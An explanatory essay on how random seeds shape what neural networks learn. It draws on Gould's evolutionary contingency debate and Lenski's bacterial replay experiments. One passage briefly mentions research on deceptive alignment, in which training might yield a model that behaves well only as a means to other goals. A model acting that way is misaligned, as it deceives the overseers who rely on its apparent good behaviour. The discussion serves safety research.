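# Random seeds and the contingency of what neural networks learn

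## What a random seed changes and how two trained models are compared

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices a computer program makes. Training a neural network involves many such choices, so training the same network twice on the same data with different seeds produces two different models. The two usually score about the same on ordinary tests, but they may answer particular questions differently, behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, or reach the same answers by different internal means. The size of these differences matters to anyone who wants to draw general conclusions from one trained model, which is normal with the largest models because retraining them costs too much.

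### Gradient descent and where chance comes in

A neural network is a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it, the weights. An input such as an image passes through several layers of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds them up and passes on a result, and the last layer produces the output, say a label. Training begins with arbitrary weights. The program takes a small batch of training examples, computes the loss (a number that measures how wrong the outputs are), and works out how the loss would change if each weight went up slightly. That list of slopes is the gradient. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

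θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

Here θₜ stands for all the weights after t steps, Bₜ for the current batch, ∇L for the gradient and η for the step size. The program repeats this update with the next batch, often for hundreds of thousands of steps. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

Chance enters this formula through θ₀ and through the batches. The starting weights have to be random because neurons in one layer that started out identical would receive identical updates and stay identical. The batches are random because the program reshuffles the examples before each epoch. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) also lists dropout, which sets randomly picked outputs inside the network to zero during training to keep the network from fitting its training examples too closely. Training an image classifier often involves augmentation too, which randomly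 flips and crops the pictures. All of these choices come from a pseudo-random number generator, a procedure that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random but is always the same for a given seed.

For language models, the seed can also change what each training sequence contains. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five sizes of small language model with nine new seeds each. Their software shuffles whole documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so two seeds produce different sequences, not just a different order of the same ones.

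The recipe is everything that stays fixed when the seed changes: the architecture (the number and kinds of layers), the data, the objective, the code, and the hyperparameters (settings such as the step size). A run is one execution of a recipe with one seed, and it produces one trained model.

### Rounding errors

Two runs with the same recipe and the same seed can still produce different models, depending on the hardware. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that runs on an ordinary processor gave identical predictions once every source of randomness was fixed. On graphics processors (GPUs), which do most training, the weights of supposedly identical runs diverged within 100 steps and the final predictions differed.

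The cause is rounding. A computer stores only a limited number of digits for each value, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes out as 0 because the format can't represent 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes out as 1. A GPU splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the pieces in an order that can change between executions.

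Developers can switch this noise off, but training becomes slower. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, report that doing so reduces speed by about 15% in cuDNN, a widely used library of GPU operations. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the whole training system of its V4 model deterministic. Determinism guarantees the same result on the same machine, but not on a different chip. *OPEN-1B* (2026) treats getting the same result across chips as a separate and stricter property, bitwise reproducibility.

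Even errors this small change the finished model. For each source of randomness, Summers and Dinneen trained 100 copies of a small image classifier, changing only that source. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Whether they varied the starting weights, the shuffling, the augmentation or only the GPU noise, pairs of finished models disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test images. They then changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three epochs, one copy had 41.27% accuracy and the other had 30.85%. Both ended near 90%, but over many repetitions the one-bit change produced roughly as much variation as a new set of starting weights.

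Their explanation is that training amplifies any difference, so its source hardly matters. This may not hold everywhere. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, reproduced the one-bit result but found that it depends on how long training lasts, and the earlier studies he collects contradict each other on whether starting weights or data order matter more. For most purposes, "the seed" can stand for all the sources of difference together.

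### A recipe as a probability distribution

Seed numbers are arbitrary, and the models from seeds 17 and 18 are no more alike than the models from any other two seeds. It is more useful to consider the whole spread of models that a training recipe would give over all seeds. Jordan defines a training algorithm A as everything needed for training except the seed, so A determines a probability distribution H_A over trained models, and each training run draws one model, h ∼ H_A. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, treat language models the same way, with a distribution p(θ) over weights.

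On this view, "this recipe produces models that do X" is a statement about a probability, and one run is a sample of size one. Even ten runs can be too few. If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a behaviour that appears in one run in ten, the chance that ten runs all miss it is about 35%. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2025) treats 10 to 50 runs as a workable sample, and many experiments have fewer.

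The distribution also depends on what the experimenter lets vary. An image generator uses one seed in training and another each time it generates images. *The FID Lottery* (2026) compared the effects of these seeds by training a generator 25 times and scoring how closely its images resembled real ones, using a standard measure. The scores had a spread of 0.44 points across training runs, compared with about 0.14 across repeated samples from one model. Generating more images from a single model reduces only the spread across samples.

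A similar mistake is easy to make with models trained in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage on broad data, in which a language model mostly learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. It takes little enough compute to repeat, so many seed experiments vary only the fine-tuning seed and start every run from the same pretrained model. These experiments measure variation from the last stage alone, not from the full pipeline. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) states this caveat about three runs of its own final stage, which share a starting point.

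### Shape and colour

Developers normally judge a model on a test set, a collection of examples that they kept out of training. If these come from the same source as the training data, the test is in-distribution. If they come from a different source, it is out-of-distribution. ("Distribution" here means the source of the inputs, and has nothing to do with the spread of models over seeds.)

Suppose a network must name the shape in a picture, and every training picture shows either a red circle or a blue square. The network can fit this data perfectly by using either the outline or the colour. If one training run learns to use the outline and another learns to use the colour, both score 100% on new pictures of red circles and blue squares. On blue circles and red squares, the first still scores 100%, but the second scores 0%.

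If a fraction c of the test pictures have mismatched shape and colour, the shape run scores 1, the colour run scores 1 − c, and the two disagree on c of the pictures. An in-distribution test has c = 0, and adding a million more red circles to it would leave the two runs tied. Shape is the right answer because the person who set the task intended it, not because of anything in the training pictures. If that person had intended colour, the scores would swap. Researchers call a recipe underspecified when it can return many models with equally good in-distribution scores.

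Real networks are less evenly balanced than this. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image classifiers on images whose shape and colour agreed perfectly, then tested how well each feature could be read off from the network's internal activity. Colour was clearly easier to read off in both architectures they tried, as it had been before training. So the recipe can favour one feature over another. However, they kept the starting weights fixed across experiments, so their result gives little evidence about how far a new seed could shift the balance.

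In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) used different random seeds to train 100 agents, programs that learn by trial and error. The agents learned to reach a yellow line in a small maze. The researchers then gave each agent a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. When the line was red, most agents went to the gem. When the line was green, many went to the line and others went to the gem, and most still navigated the maze competently.

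This split mostly reflects which colour channel an agent uses to detect the target, rather than a preference for shape or colour. Digital images encode yellow as red plus green, so an agent that had learned to detect the target through the green channel would treat a green line as the target. In a follow-up with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for slightly more than half of the variance in its choice between the red line and the gem. Training runs can therefore differ in rules that a person would not think to test.

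### Four levels of comparison

Whether two models are "the same" depends on the level at which one compares them.

The most literal way to compare two trained models is to check whether their weights are equal. The next is to compare their individual predictions, which can differ even when average accuracy is the same. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of the test images may disagree on none of them, or on as many as 20% if their mistakes never coincide. Summers and Dinneen's models disagree on almost 11%, about halfway between these extremes. For multiple-choice questions, van der Wal and colleagues use Cohen's κ, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Language models output a probability for every possible next word, so Fehlauer and colleagues compare two models' full probability distributions, p and q, by their Kullback–Leibler divergence,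 Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)), which is zero only if the models agree exactly.

The shape run and the colour run differ at the level of generalization. They make the same prediction on every in-distribution input but differ on out-of-distribution inputs.

The last level is the internal algorithm, the procedure by which a network gets from input to output. One program can add the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, while another computes n(n + 1)/2. No test of their outputs can distinguish them, but an engineer who found the loop in the first program would be wrong to expect one in the second.

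Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures, that two networks with similar outputs can have quite different internals, although networks with different outputs must also differ internally. High agreement on a given test set may also mean only that its inputs were easy.

### Why different weights prove nothing by themselves

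Weights seem the natural place to look for differences, but they are a poor guide because of permutation symmetry. Take a network with one hidden layer, that is, one layer between input and output. Its output is a sum with one term per hidden neuron:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂x + b₂) + …

Here wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights of neuron j, aⱼ is its outgoing weight, and σ is a fixed simple function. Because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, swapping neurons 1 and 2 together with all their weights changes the list of weights but not the function.

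Suppose the two neurons contribute 3·σ(x − 1) and 5·σ(2x), where σ replaces negative values with zero. At x = 2 the output is 3 + 20 = 23, whichever neuron is stored first. Yet the two orders give lists of parameters that differ in every entry. Averaging the two lists would change the function the network computes, since both neurons would become 4·σ(1.5x − 0.5) and the output at x = 2 would drop to 20.

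The number of such relabellings grows very fast. A network with hidden layers of n₁, n₂, … neurons has at least n₁! × n₂! × … of them, so two layers of ten neurons allow about 13 trillion. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) traces this count to work by Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues other symmetries along with reordering. With the σ used above, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged. In transformers, the architecture of current language models, some matrices can undergo any invertible transformation without changing the output, as long as a neighbouring matrix undoes it.

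So two runs with entirely different weights may still be the same model under another labelling. In practice they usually are not. Relabelled copies of one network would agree on every test image, but Summers and Dinneen's classifiers disagreed on a tenth of them.

### Recipe or run

The question is which properties of a trained model come from the recipe, and so would appear in nearly every run, and which depend on the particular run. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould similarly asked whether evolution would turn out the same way if it started over.

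Changing the seed can alter one aspect of a learned property and leave another the same. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) trained 15 image classifiers that differed only in the seed for their starting weights. They showed each network an object and two candidate matches, one with the same shape and one with the same colour, and recorded how often the network's internal features put the object closer to the shape match. All 15 favoured shape, and their test accuracies were nearly identical. But the strength of the preference varied, with a mean of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale where 0.5 means no preference, and accuracy did not predict it. The training recipe the networks shared therefore seems to determine the direction of the preference but not its exact strength, which varies from run to run.

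A second network trained on each classifier's output, with the classifier left unchanged, acquired that classifier's degree of preference. An experimenter who varied only the second network's seed, using a single classifier, would probably have found almost no variation in the preference and might have attributed it to the training recipe rather than to the one run that produced the classifier.

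## Gould's replayed tape and three meanings of contingency

An outcome is contingent if it could have turned out differently. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Stephen Jay Gould claimed that most of the history of animal life is contingent. He imagined rewinding the tape of life to some point in the distant past, erasing everything that happened afterwards, and letting it run again. He expected the replay to look nothing like the original. Biologists and philosophers still disagree about whether he was right and about what he meant. The disagreement over his meaning is useful for studying neural networks because it separated several claims that the word "contingent" is used for.

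### The Burgess Shale

The fossils come from the Burgess Shale, a bed of rock in British Columbia about 505 million years old. Charles Walcott, who collected tens of thousands of them in the early twentieth century, sorted them into known groups of animals. Decades later, Harry Whittington at Cambridge and his students Derek Briggs and Simon Conway Morris re-examined the fossils and found that many of the animals were much stranger than Walcott's classification suggested. *Opabinia*, for instance, had five eyes and a nozzle at the front of its head. Gould inferred that the Cambrian seas held more basic body plans than exist today, and that most of them died out.

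Gould considered two explanations for why a few lineages survived. One was that the survivors had better anatomy, in which case the same lineages would survive every replay. The other was that the animals were all about equally well adapted, so survival was more like a lottery and different lineages would survive each time. A lottery that picked ten survivors from a hundred designs would have about 17 trillion possible outcomes. One of the actual survivors was *Pikaia*, which he took to be the ancestor of all vertebrates. If that lottery were fair, *Pikaia* would survive one replay in ten on average, and the other replays would have no fish, birds or people.

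The lottery is the weak point of Gould's argument. The philosopher of science Wong, in *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability*, points out that Gould never explicitly justified it, and that later fossil finds in China and Greenland suggest the Cambrian was less varied than he described. Wong's *The Neo-Gouldian Argument for Evolutionary Contingency* concludes that the argument can hold even with less variety, and that mass extinctions offer the most plausible support for the lottery.

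### Conway Morris and convergent evolution

Conway Morris, whose work on the fossils Gould had relied on, came to the opposite conclusion. *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe* (2003) argues from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits independently. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, both have eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a retina, although their last common ancestor had no such eye. If very different lineages keep evolving the same few solutions, removing *Pikaia* makes little difference, because some other lineage would evolve similar traits instead. Conway Morris held that humans became inevitable once life on Earth had begun. As Wong notes, he left open whether life was bound to begin.

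A list of convergences is not enough to establish this, because it leaves out the lineages that faced the same problem and never evolved the trait. Many convergences occur between close relatives, which share much of their genetic starting material. Wong also lists assumptions that must hold before natural selection makes a form inevitable, including that there are only a few best solutions, that the variations needed to reach them arise, and that the environment rewards the same forms in every replay. The first assumption can easily fail for a neural network, as the example of red circles and blue squares showed.

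### Same start or altered start

Gould described his experiment in two ways. In some passages, the tape runs again "from an identical starting point". In others, he says that if you "alter any early event, ever so slightly", evolution takes a radically different course. In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty distinguished these two claims, calling the first the unpredictability version of contingency and the second the causal-dependence version.

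Unpredictability means that the same starting state in the same environment can lead to more than one outcome. Beatty traces it to random mutations and the order in which they occur. Selection still operates in every replay, but it doesn't guarantee the same outcome.

Causal dependence means that the outcome would have been different if a particular earlier event or state had been different. Beatty's example of a process without it is a marble at the bottom of a bowl. The marble could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, and its position gives no clue about where it started. Whales, by contrast, carry evidence of their origins. Like fish, they have no legs, but they still have the remains of a pelvis from their four-legged ancestors. Beatty also combines the two versions, since an earlier state can be necessary for an outcome without being sufficient for it.

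Commentators disagree about which version Gould had in mind. Powell, Mikhalevich and Clayton, in *Convergent minds*, read him mainly as claiming that outcomes depend on small changes in initial conditions. Beatty argues in a later blog essay, *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, that Gould meant a replay from an identical start. Gould's key replay begins with all the Burgess animals still alive, and starting the tape with *Pikaia* already removed would not show whether its survival was luck. Wong suspects that Gould may not have cared much about the distinction, since history turns out differently in both versions.

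A replay from an identical start could turn out differently only if the world contains real chance, because deterministic laws would always produce the same future from the same state. Beatty thinks Gould would have accepted that. Neural networks trained with the same recipe can differ without real chance. On deterministic hardware, a run with the same recipe and seed repeats exactly, but the outcome can't be predicted from the recipe alone, because the recipe leaves out the seed. Similarly, a biologist who calls two populations "identical" leaves out whatever determines the next mutation.

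Wong reports an objection by the philosopher Derek Turner that the word "unpredictability" suggests a fact about what observers don't know, when the claim is about how evolution itself behaves. The word can mislead in the same way about training, because the spread of models over seeds is a property of the training recipe, whether or not anyone has measured it.

### Dependence without chance

A process can be fully deterministic and still depend on a tiny early difference. Take a model with a single weight w and the loss

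L(w) = (w² − 1)²/4

which is lowest at w = 1 and at w = −1. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent changes the weight by 0.1(w − w³) at each step. From w = 0.01, the weight climbs slowly at first and after 100 steps is within 0.0001 of 1. From w = −0.01, it ends up just as close to −1. No step involves chance, and anyone who knows the starting weight can predict the result. Yet a difference of 0.02 at the start leads to opposite solutions.

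An outcome can also depend causally on an earlier event and still be nearly inevitable, if the earlier event was nearly inevitable too. Wong takes this point from Yemima Ben-Menahem, who made it about human history, and illustrates it with a marble released into a bowl that has two wells. The marble ends up in the well on the side where it is released, so if a right-handed person always releases it on the right, it ends up in the right well practically every time. Similarly, when fine-tuning experiments all start from one pretrained model, a behaviour may depend entirely on something that happened in pretraining and still appear in every fine-tuning run.

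The reverse is also possible. Suppose a program trains two models and then tosses a coin to choose which one to release. Nobody can predict the choice, but nothing that happened during training affects it.

### Path dependence

The philosopher Eric Desjardins added a third meaning, path dependence. His doctoral thesis, *Historicity in biology*, starts from the idea that historical processes retain information from the past. He later distinguished path dependence from dependence on initial conditions, as Ereshefsky (2014) summarises in *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency*. The chance that someone dies of radiation exposure, for example, depends largely on an initial condition, the dose. In a path-dependent process, the events along the way and their order also affect the chance of an outcome.

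As Wong presents it, Desjardins's account requires more than one possible path, more than one possible outcome, and outcome probabilities that change with the path:

P(outcome | path 1) ≠ P(outcome | path 2)

Path dependence is a stricter condition than unpredictability. Suppose a process passes through state A or state B with equal probability and then ends in X or Y. If both states lead to X half the time, the outcome is unpredictable but the path makes no difference. If A leads to X nine times in ten and B leads to X one time in ten, the process is path-dependent. Both processes end in X half the time overall, so an experimenter has to record the intermediate state as well as the final outcome to tell them apart.

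The order of events can matter because the effect of one event may depend on an earlier one. In Ereshefsky's example, a useful trait may need several mutations, and some must be in place before the last one has any effect, so the same mutations in another order may never produce the trait.

Some effects of order fade. Economists often use a weaker definition of path dependence, which requires only that early choices change the chances of what comes next. Wong points out that a process can meet this definition even if every path leads to the same end. Training can behave this way. Suppose each update moves a single weight halfway towards a target, and two training examples have the targets 0 and 10. Starting from 4, the order 0, 10 takes the weight to 2 and then to 6, while the order 10, 0 takes it to 7 and then to 3.5. If both copies then see the same ten further examples in the same order,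 each example halves the gap between them, which shrinks from 2.5 to about 0.002. With the earlier loss, which has two low points, a change of order could make a permanent difference if it left the weight on the other side of zero.

### Three questions about a training run

Gould thought nobody could ever perform his experiment. Biologists have since performed many small replays, which *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) describes. Replays are easier still with neural networks, because a developer can restore the exact starting state. Testing each meaning of contingency requires a different experiment.

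To measure unpredictability, meaning how much a recipe's outcomes vary, an experimenter trains many models with different seeds and records how often each outcome appears. These frequencies do not show where the variation comes from, because a new seed usually changes both the starting weights and the order of the data.

An outcome is contingent in the sense of causal dependence if the model would have turned out differently without one particular event. To test this, the experimenter repeats the run with the same seed and changes only that event, for example by leaving out one batch. The hardware has to be deterministic, or rounding noise will change the run as well. Summers and Dinneen did an experiment of this kind when they changed the last digit of one weight, and their result shows how easy it is to misread such experiments. If almost any change leads to a different model, then getting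 a different model after removing a batch does not show that the batch's content mattered, because removing any other batch might have had a similar effect. A better test repeats the rest of training many times with the batch and many times without it, varying the later randomness, and checks whether the probability of the outcome changes. Experiments that branch several runs from one checkpoint use this idea.

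To test for path dependence, an experimenter trains on the same data in a different order and checks whether the result changes. The starting weights and the set of examples must stay fixed. This can be difficult because a new shuffle can also change what the training sequences contain, as it did for van der Wal and colleagues. Random reshuffling can show that order matters, but to find out which orders matter, the experimenter has to choose them deliberately, for example by putting easy examples first. The experimenter can then use saved checkpoints to see which states each run passed through.

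Anyone who claims that a property is contingent therefore needs to name the source of the contingency. McConwell and Currie make this point about biology in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency*. Gould used contingency to argue that natural selection alone cannot explain the large-scale history of life. They reply that such an argument needs an account of contingency tied to a particular pattern and process, and that philosophers had mostly described the structure of contingent histories without examining what produced them. Saying that a property of a trained network "depends on the seed" likewise leaves out the process that makes it depend on the seed.

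### "Path dependence" in machine learning

The AI safety researchers Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger (2022) applied the term to neural networks, with a much broader meaning. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, they define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. ("Inductive biases" are the tendencies that make training favour some solutions over others.) Hubinger had already used the idea in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, about whether training might produce a model that behaves well only as a means to other goals. He considered worlds with high and low path dependence separately because researchers understood inductive biases poorly.

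In the high world, the circuits that form early in training differ between runs and survive to the end. A developer could inspect a model halfway through training and expect the findings to hold for the finished model, and an early correction would tend to last. But two companies using nearly the same recipe might get models with different goals. In the low world, runs end up alike whatever order they learn things in. Late training often replaces early circuits, so findings from halfway through may not hold at the end.

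The post divides path dependence into eight aspects that cover all three of the philosophers' meanings. Variation across seeds is unpredictability, while sensitivity to small changes in the setup, or to an early intervention, is causal dependence. The survival of early circuits and the ability to predict the final model from a halfway checkpoint come closest to what Desjardins meant. Hebbar and Hubinger acknowledge that these aspects could vary separately, and that grouping them relies on an unproven guess that they are correlated.

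Simple cases show how the guess could fail. In the coin-toss example, the result varies from run to run, but no halfway check can predict it. In the model with one weight, a check at any point predicts the result perfectly, but the starting weight already determines that result, so Desjardins would call this dependence on initial conditions. A study that finds large differences between seeds therefore gives little evidence, by itself, that early checks or early corrections will work.

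A commenter on the post doubted that one answer holds for all of machine learning, since some training processes may be highly path-dependent and others not. The commenter also noted that low path dependence is especially hard to prove, because it would require showing that two models with different weights are equivalent on practically all inputs.

### Degree and level of description

Contingency is usually a matter of degree. Wong proposes that an outcome is more contingent the less probable it is within a stated range of scenarios. For a neural network, the range might include only different seeds, or also different step sizes and datasets. A property that appears under every seed might disappear when the step size changes.

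The probability of an outcome also depends on where the replay starts. In one of Wong's examples, an outcome requires three events in a row, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6. Its probability at the outset is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6, or about 7%. Once the first two events have happened, it is 60%. Similarly, a trained behaviour could be unlikely at the start of training and close to certain by the middle.

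Desjardins suggests several measures of path dependence, including how much the possible outcomes differ and how far the path shifts their probabilities. Causal dependence, as Beatty defines it, has no degrees, because the outcome either depends on the event or does not. Ben-Menahem and the philosopher Russell Powell instead ask how large a change in the initial conditions is needed to alter the outcome, which is more sensitive when a smaller change is enough.

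The answer also depends on how we describe the outcome. Beatty discusses the *Anolis* lizards of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. No species lives on more than one of these islands, but each island has a short-legged type that lives on twigs and a longer-legged type that lives on trunks and on the ground. Evolution therefore had the same outcome on all four islands if we compare ways of life, but not if we compare species. Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers likewise have similar average accuracy but differ in their individual predictions.

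A more detailed description of an outcome can never be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Almost any outcome therefore looks inevitable when described vaguely enough and accidental when described in enough detail. This explains part of the disagreement between Gould and Conway Morris. A replay that produced animals with good eyes but no vertebrates would support Gould if one compared lineages, and Conway Morris if one compared eyes. They disagreed directly about human-level intelligence, which Gould thought a replay would be unlikely to produce and Conway Morris thought was bound to appear once life had begun.

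## Replay experiments in evolutionary biology

Bacteria make Gould's experiment possible on a small scale. A single cell can found many genetically identical populations, the bacteria go through several generations a day, and they survive freezing. A biologist can therefore run the same stretch of evolution many times, or thaw an old sample and restart from there.

### Twelve populations with one ancestor

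In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, from a single clone. They were identical apart from a harmless genetic marker in six of them. Each population lives in its own flask of broth with a little glucose for food. Every day a researcher moves 1% of each population into fresh broth, where it grows a hundredfold. That takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 doublings. The lab freezes a sample of each population every 75 days, or about 500 generations. According to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, the experiment has passed 70,000 generations.

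No other bacteria enter the flasks, and the conditions stay the same. The populations can differ only because different mutations arise in them, in a different order, and because the cells that end up in the 1% are a matter of chance. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes what happened over the first 50,000 generations.

Many of the same changes occurred in all twelve populations. Every population became fitter, meaning that it outgrew the ancestor when the two competed in one flask, and the gains came quickly at first and then slowed. The cells also became larger. All twelve populations lost the ability to feed on ribose, another sugar, through similar deletions of DNA. Most genes had not mutated in any population, but at least three had mutated in all twelve, which suggests that selection favoured changes in those genes. The exact mutations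 within a gene usually differed between populations.

The populations also differed. Half of them evolved faulty DNA repair and began to accumulate mutations much faster. In one population, two kinds of cell have coexisted since before generation 6,000. One grows faster on glucose, while the other survives better once the glucose runs out, partly by feeding on the remains of the first.

The populations also differed far more on foods they had not evolved on. After 2,000 generations, their changes in fitness varied about a hundred times as much on the sugars maltose and lactose as on glucose. Selection had pushed all twelve towards fast growth on glucose, but their growth on maltose had changed only as a side effect, which differed between populations. Networks that score the same on an in-distribution test but disagree on unfamiliar inputs show the same pattern.

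### Separating adaptation, chance and history

Travisano and colleagues (1995) used these differences to measure how much a population's past affects its later evolution. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* describes how they took one clone from each of the twelve populations at generation 2,000, founded three new populations from each clone, and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations with maltose instead of glucose.

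The three copies of each founder make it possible to separate three influences. The final fitness of copy j from founder i can be written as

yᵢⱼ = μ + hᵢ + cᵢⱼ

where μ is the average over all 36 populations. Adaptation is the difference between μ and the founders' average fitness on maltose at the start. History is hᵢ, the amount by which all the descendants of founder i tend to lie above or below that average. Chance is cᵢⱼ, the remaining difference between copies with the same founder. With only one copy per founder, nobody could tell h from c. Even with three, some chance remains in each founder's average, so the variance of those averages is σ²(h) + σ²(c)/3, and the experimenter has to subtract the second term to estimate the first.

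Suppose two founders start with fitnesses of 0.70 and 1.10. After evolution, three copies of the first have fitnesses of 1.18, 1.20 and 1.22, and three copies of the second have 1.20, 1.22 and 1.24. Average fitness has risen from 0.90 to 1.21, so adaptation accounts for an increase of 0.31. The gap between the two founders' lines, which reflects their different histories, has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.02. That is no larger than the gaps between copies of one founder, so history has almost no effect on final fitness.

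The real experiment had a similar result. The clones varied widely in initial fitness on maltose, but their descendants quickly converged. Later experiments of this design often found that fitness converged too, while genetic differences persisted. Some also found that history limited the convergence. For example, two closely related strains of a virus differed clearly in how much further they could adapt.

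How far back the differences go may also matter. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* started from four wild strains of *E. coli*, which had long separate histories, and gave copies of each strain one of three beneficial mutations. Together with the unaltered strains, this made 16 founders. Three populations from each founder evolved in each of four environments, for a total of 192 populations. Both the strains' long histories and the recent single mutations affected fitness after 2,000 generations, but only the mutations had predictable effects.

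### The population that learned to eat citrate

The broth in Lenski's flasks has always contained citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron, at about twelve times the concentration of the glucose. When oxygen is present, *E. coli* can't feed on citrate because it doesn't make the protein that would carry it into the cell. Biologists use this inability to help identify the species.

On 25 January 2003, a researcher noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the other eleven. Contamination had caused every earlier case, so the lab threw the population away and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks the flask was cloudy again. Tests showed that its bacteria were growing on citrate and that their DNA carried mutations known only from this population. The restart had been an accidental replay, and it repeated the outcome because weak citrate users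 had appeared before generation 31,500.

There were two possible explanations for why citrate use evolved so late and in only one flask. It could have required a single, extremely rare mutation that might have occurred in any population at any time, or it could have depended on an earlier mutation that this population happened to have. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by thawing clones from many points in the population's past and letting them evolve again. Under the first explanation, clones of every age should produce citrate users equally often, whereas under the second, only clones from after the earlier mutation should produce them, or at least they should do so more often.

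They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones taken from the first 15,000 generations. In *Replaying Evolution* (American Scientist, 2017), Blount reports 17 recurrences among more than 40 trillion cells tested over the whole project, with all 17 coming from clones of generation 20,000 or later. If every cell had had the same small chance of evolving citrate use, about seven of the 17 should have come from the ancestor and the early clones. Assuming the recurrences were independent, the probability that none would is roughly one in ten thousand. Blount and colleagues also found that the later clones did not have a higher general mutation rate, which would have been the simplest alternative explanation. They concluded that some enabling mutation had arisen by generation 20,000.

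The enabling mutation raised the odds that the trait would evolve, but the trait was still very unlikely in any one replay from a late clone, since it recurred only 17 times in 40 trillion cells.

Later work traced how the odds had changed. The early cells had evolved to consume glucose quickly but wastefully, leaking acetate into the broth, and other cells evolved to feed on the acetate. Three successive mutations made them better at this. Acetate and citrate pass through the same chemical cycle in the cell, so adapting to acetate also prepared the cells to use citrate. Around generation 31,000, a stretch of DNA was copied next to itself, which put the gene for the citrate carrier under the control of a switch that is on when oxygen is present. When researchers removed the third acetate mutation from early citrate users, the ability to use citrate made the cells sick. Some other populations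 had one or two of these mutations, but none had all three.

The odds of evolving citrate use had not risen steadily. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that the ability would have been slightly useful to the original ancestor. But at that stage, mutations that improved growth on glucose were spreading so fast that a rare citrate user could not have kept up, and those mutations then made the ability harmful. Weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve only after further changes, and after the rapid improvement on glucose ended. From then on, selection favoured each improvement directly, and Blount no longer considers the rest of the process contingent.

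### Was the long wait an artefact?

Van Hofwegen and colleagues (2016) obtained citrate-using *E. coli* quickly by selecting for the trait directly. They took this as evidence that the long wait in Lenski's flasks came from the conditions there rather than from a rare historical event. Blount, Lenski and the biologist Jonathan Losos answer in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that obtaining these mutants took prolonged, intense and focused selection. Blount adds in *American Scientist* that *E. coli* does not normally face such selection in nature or in the laboratory.

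Both sides can be right because their claims cover different ranges of conditions. The fast experiments show that *E. coli* can gain the trait without this one population's history, so the trait is not inherently nearly impossible to evolve. They do not explain why, under the same conditions, late clones produced citrate users and early clones did not. Within Lenski's experiment, the trait depended on what had happened before generation 20,000.

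### Three kinds of replay

*Contingency and determinism in evolution* sorts laboratory replays into three designs. In a parallel replay, identical populations evolve at the same time under identical conditions, as Lenski's twelve do. In an analytic replay, the experimenter restarts a population from frozen samples of different ages and looks for when an outcome became more or less likely. Blount devised this method for the citrate question. In a historical difference experiment, populations with different histories move to the same new environment, as in the maltose study.

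The review covers 51 studies of 17 species. Of these, 35 used parallel replays, 14 used historical differences and five used analytic replays, with some studies combining designs. The studies were chosen for variety and their results were not pooled statistically, so the review can't be used to estimate how often evolution repeats itself. Across the studies, populations with the same ancestor usually evolve in the same general direction, and they resemble one another most in overall fitness, less in the traits behind it and least in their DNA. Convergence also becomes less likely the longer the populations have been apart and the more their earlier environments differed.

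Analytic replays can also show that current fitness sometimes fails to predict which lineage will take over. In *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived four clones from another of Lenski's populations. Two carried mutations that later took over the population, and two carried mutations that later died out. The eventual winners were less fit than the other two at the time. When the researchers replayed evolution many times from each clone, the eventual winners were more likely to gain mutations with large benefits, because of how mutations in two of their genes interacted.

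### Evolution inside a computer

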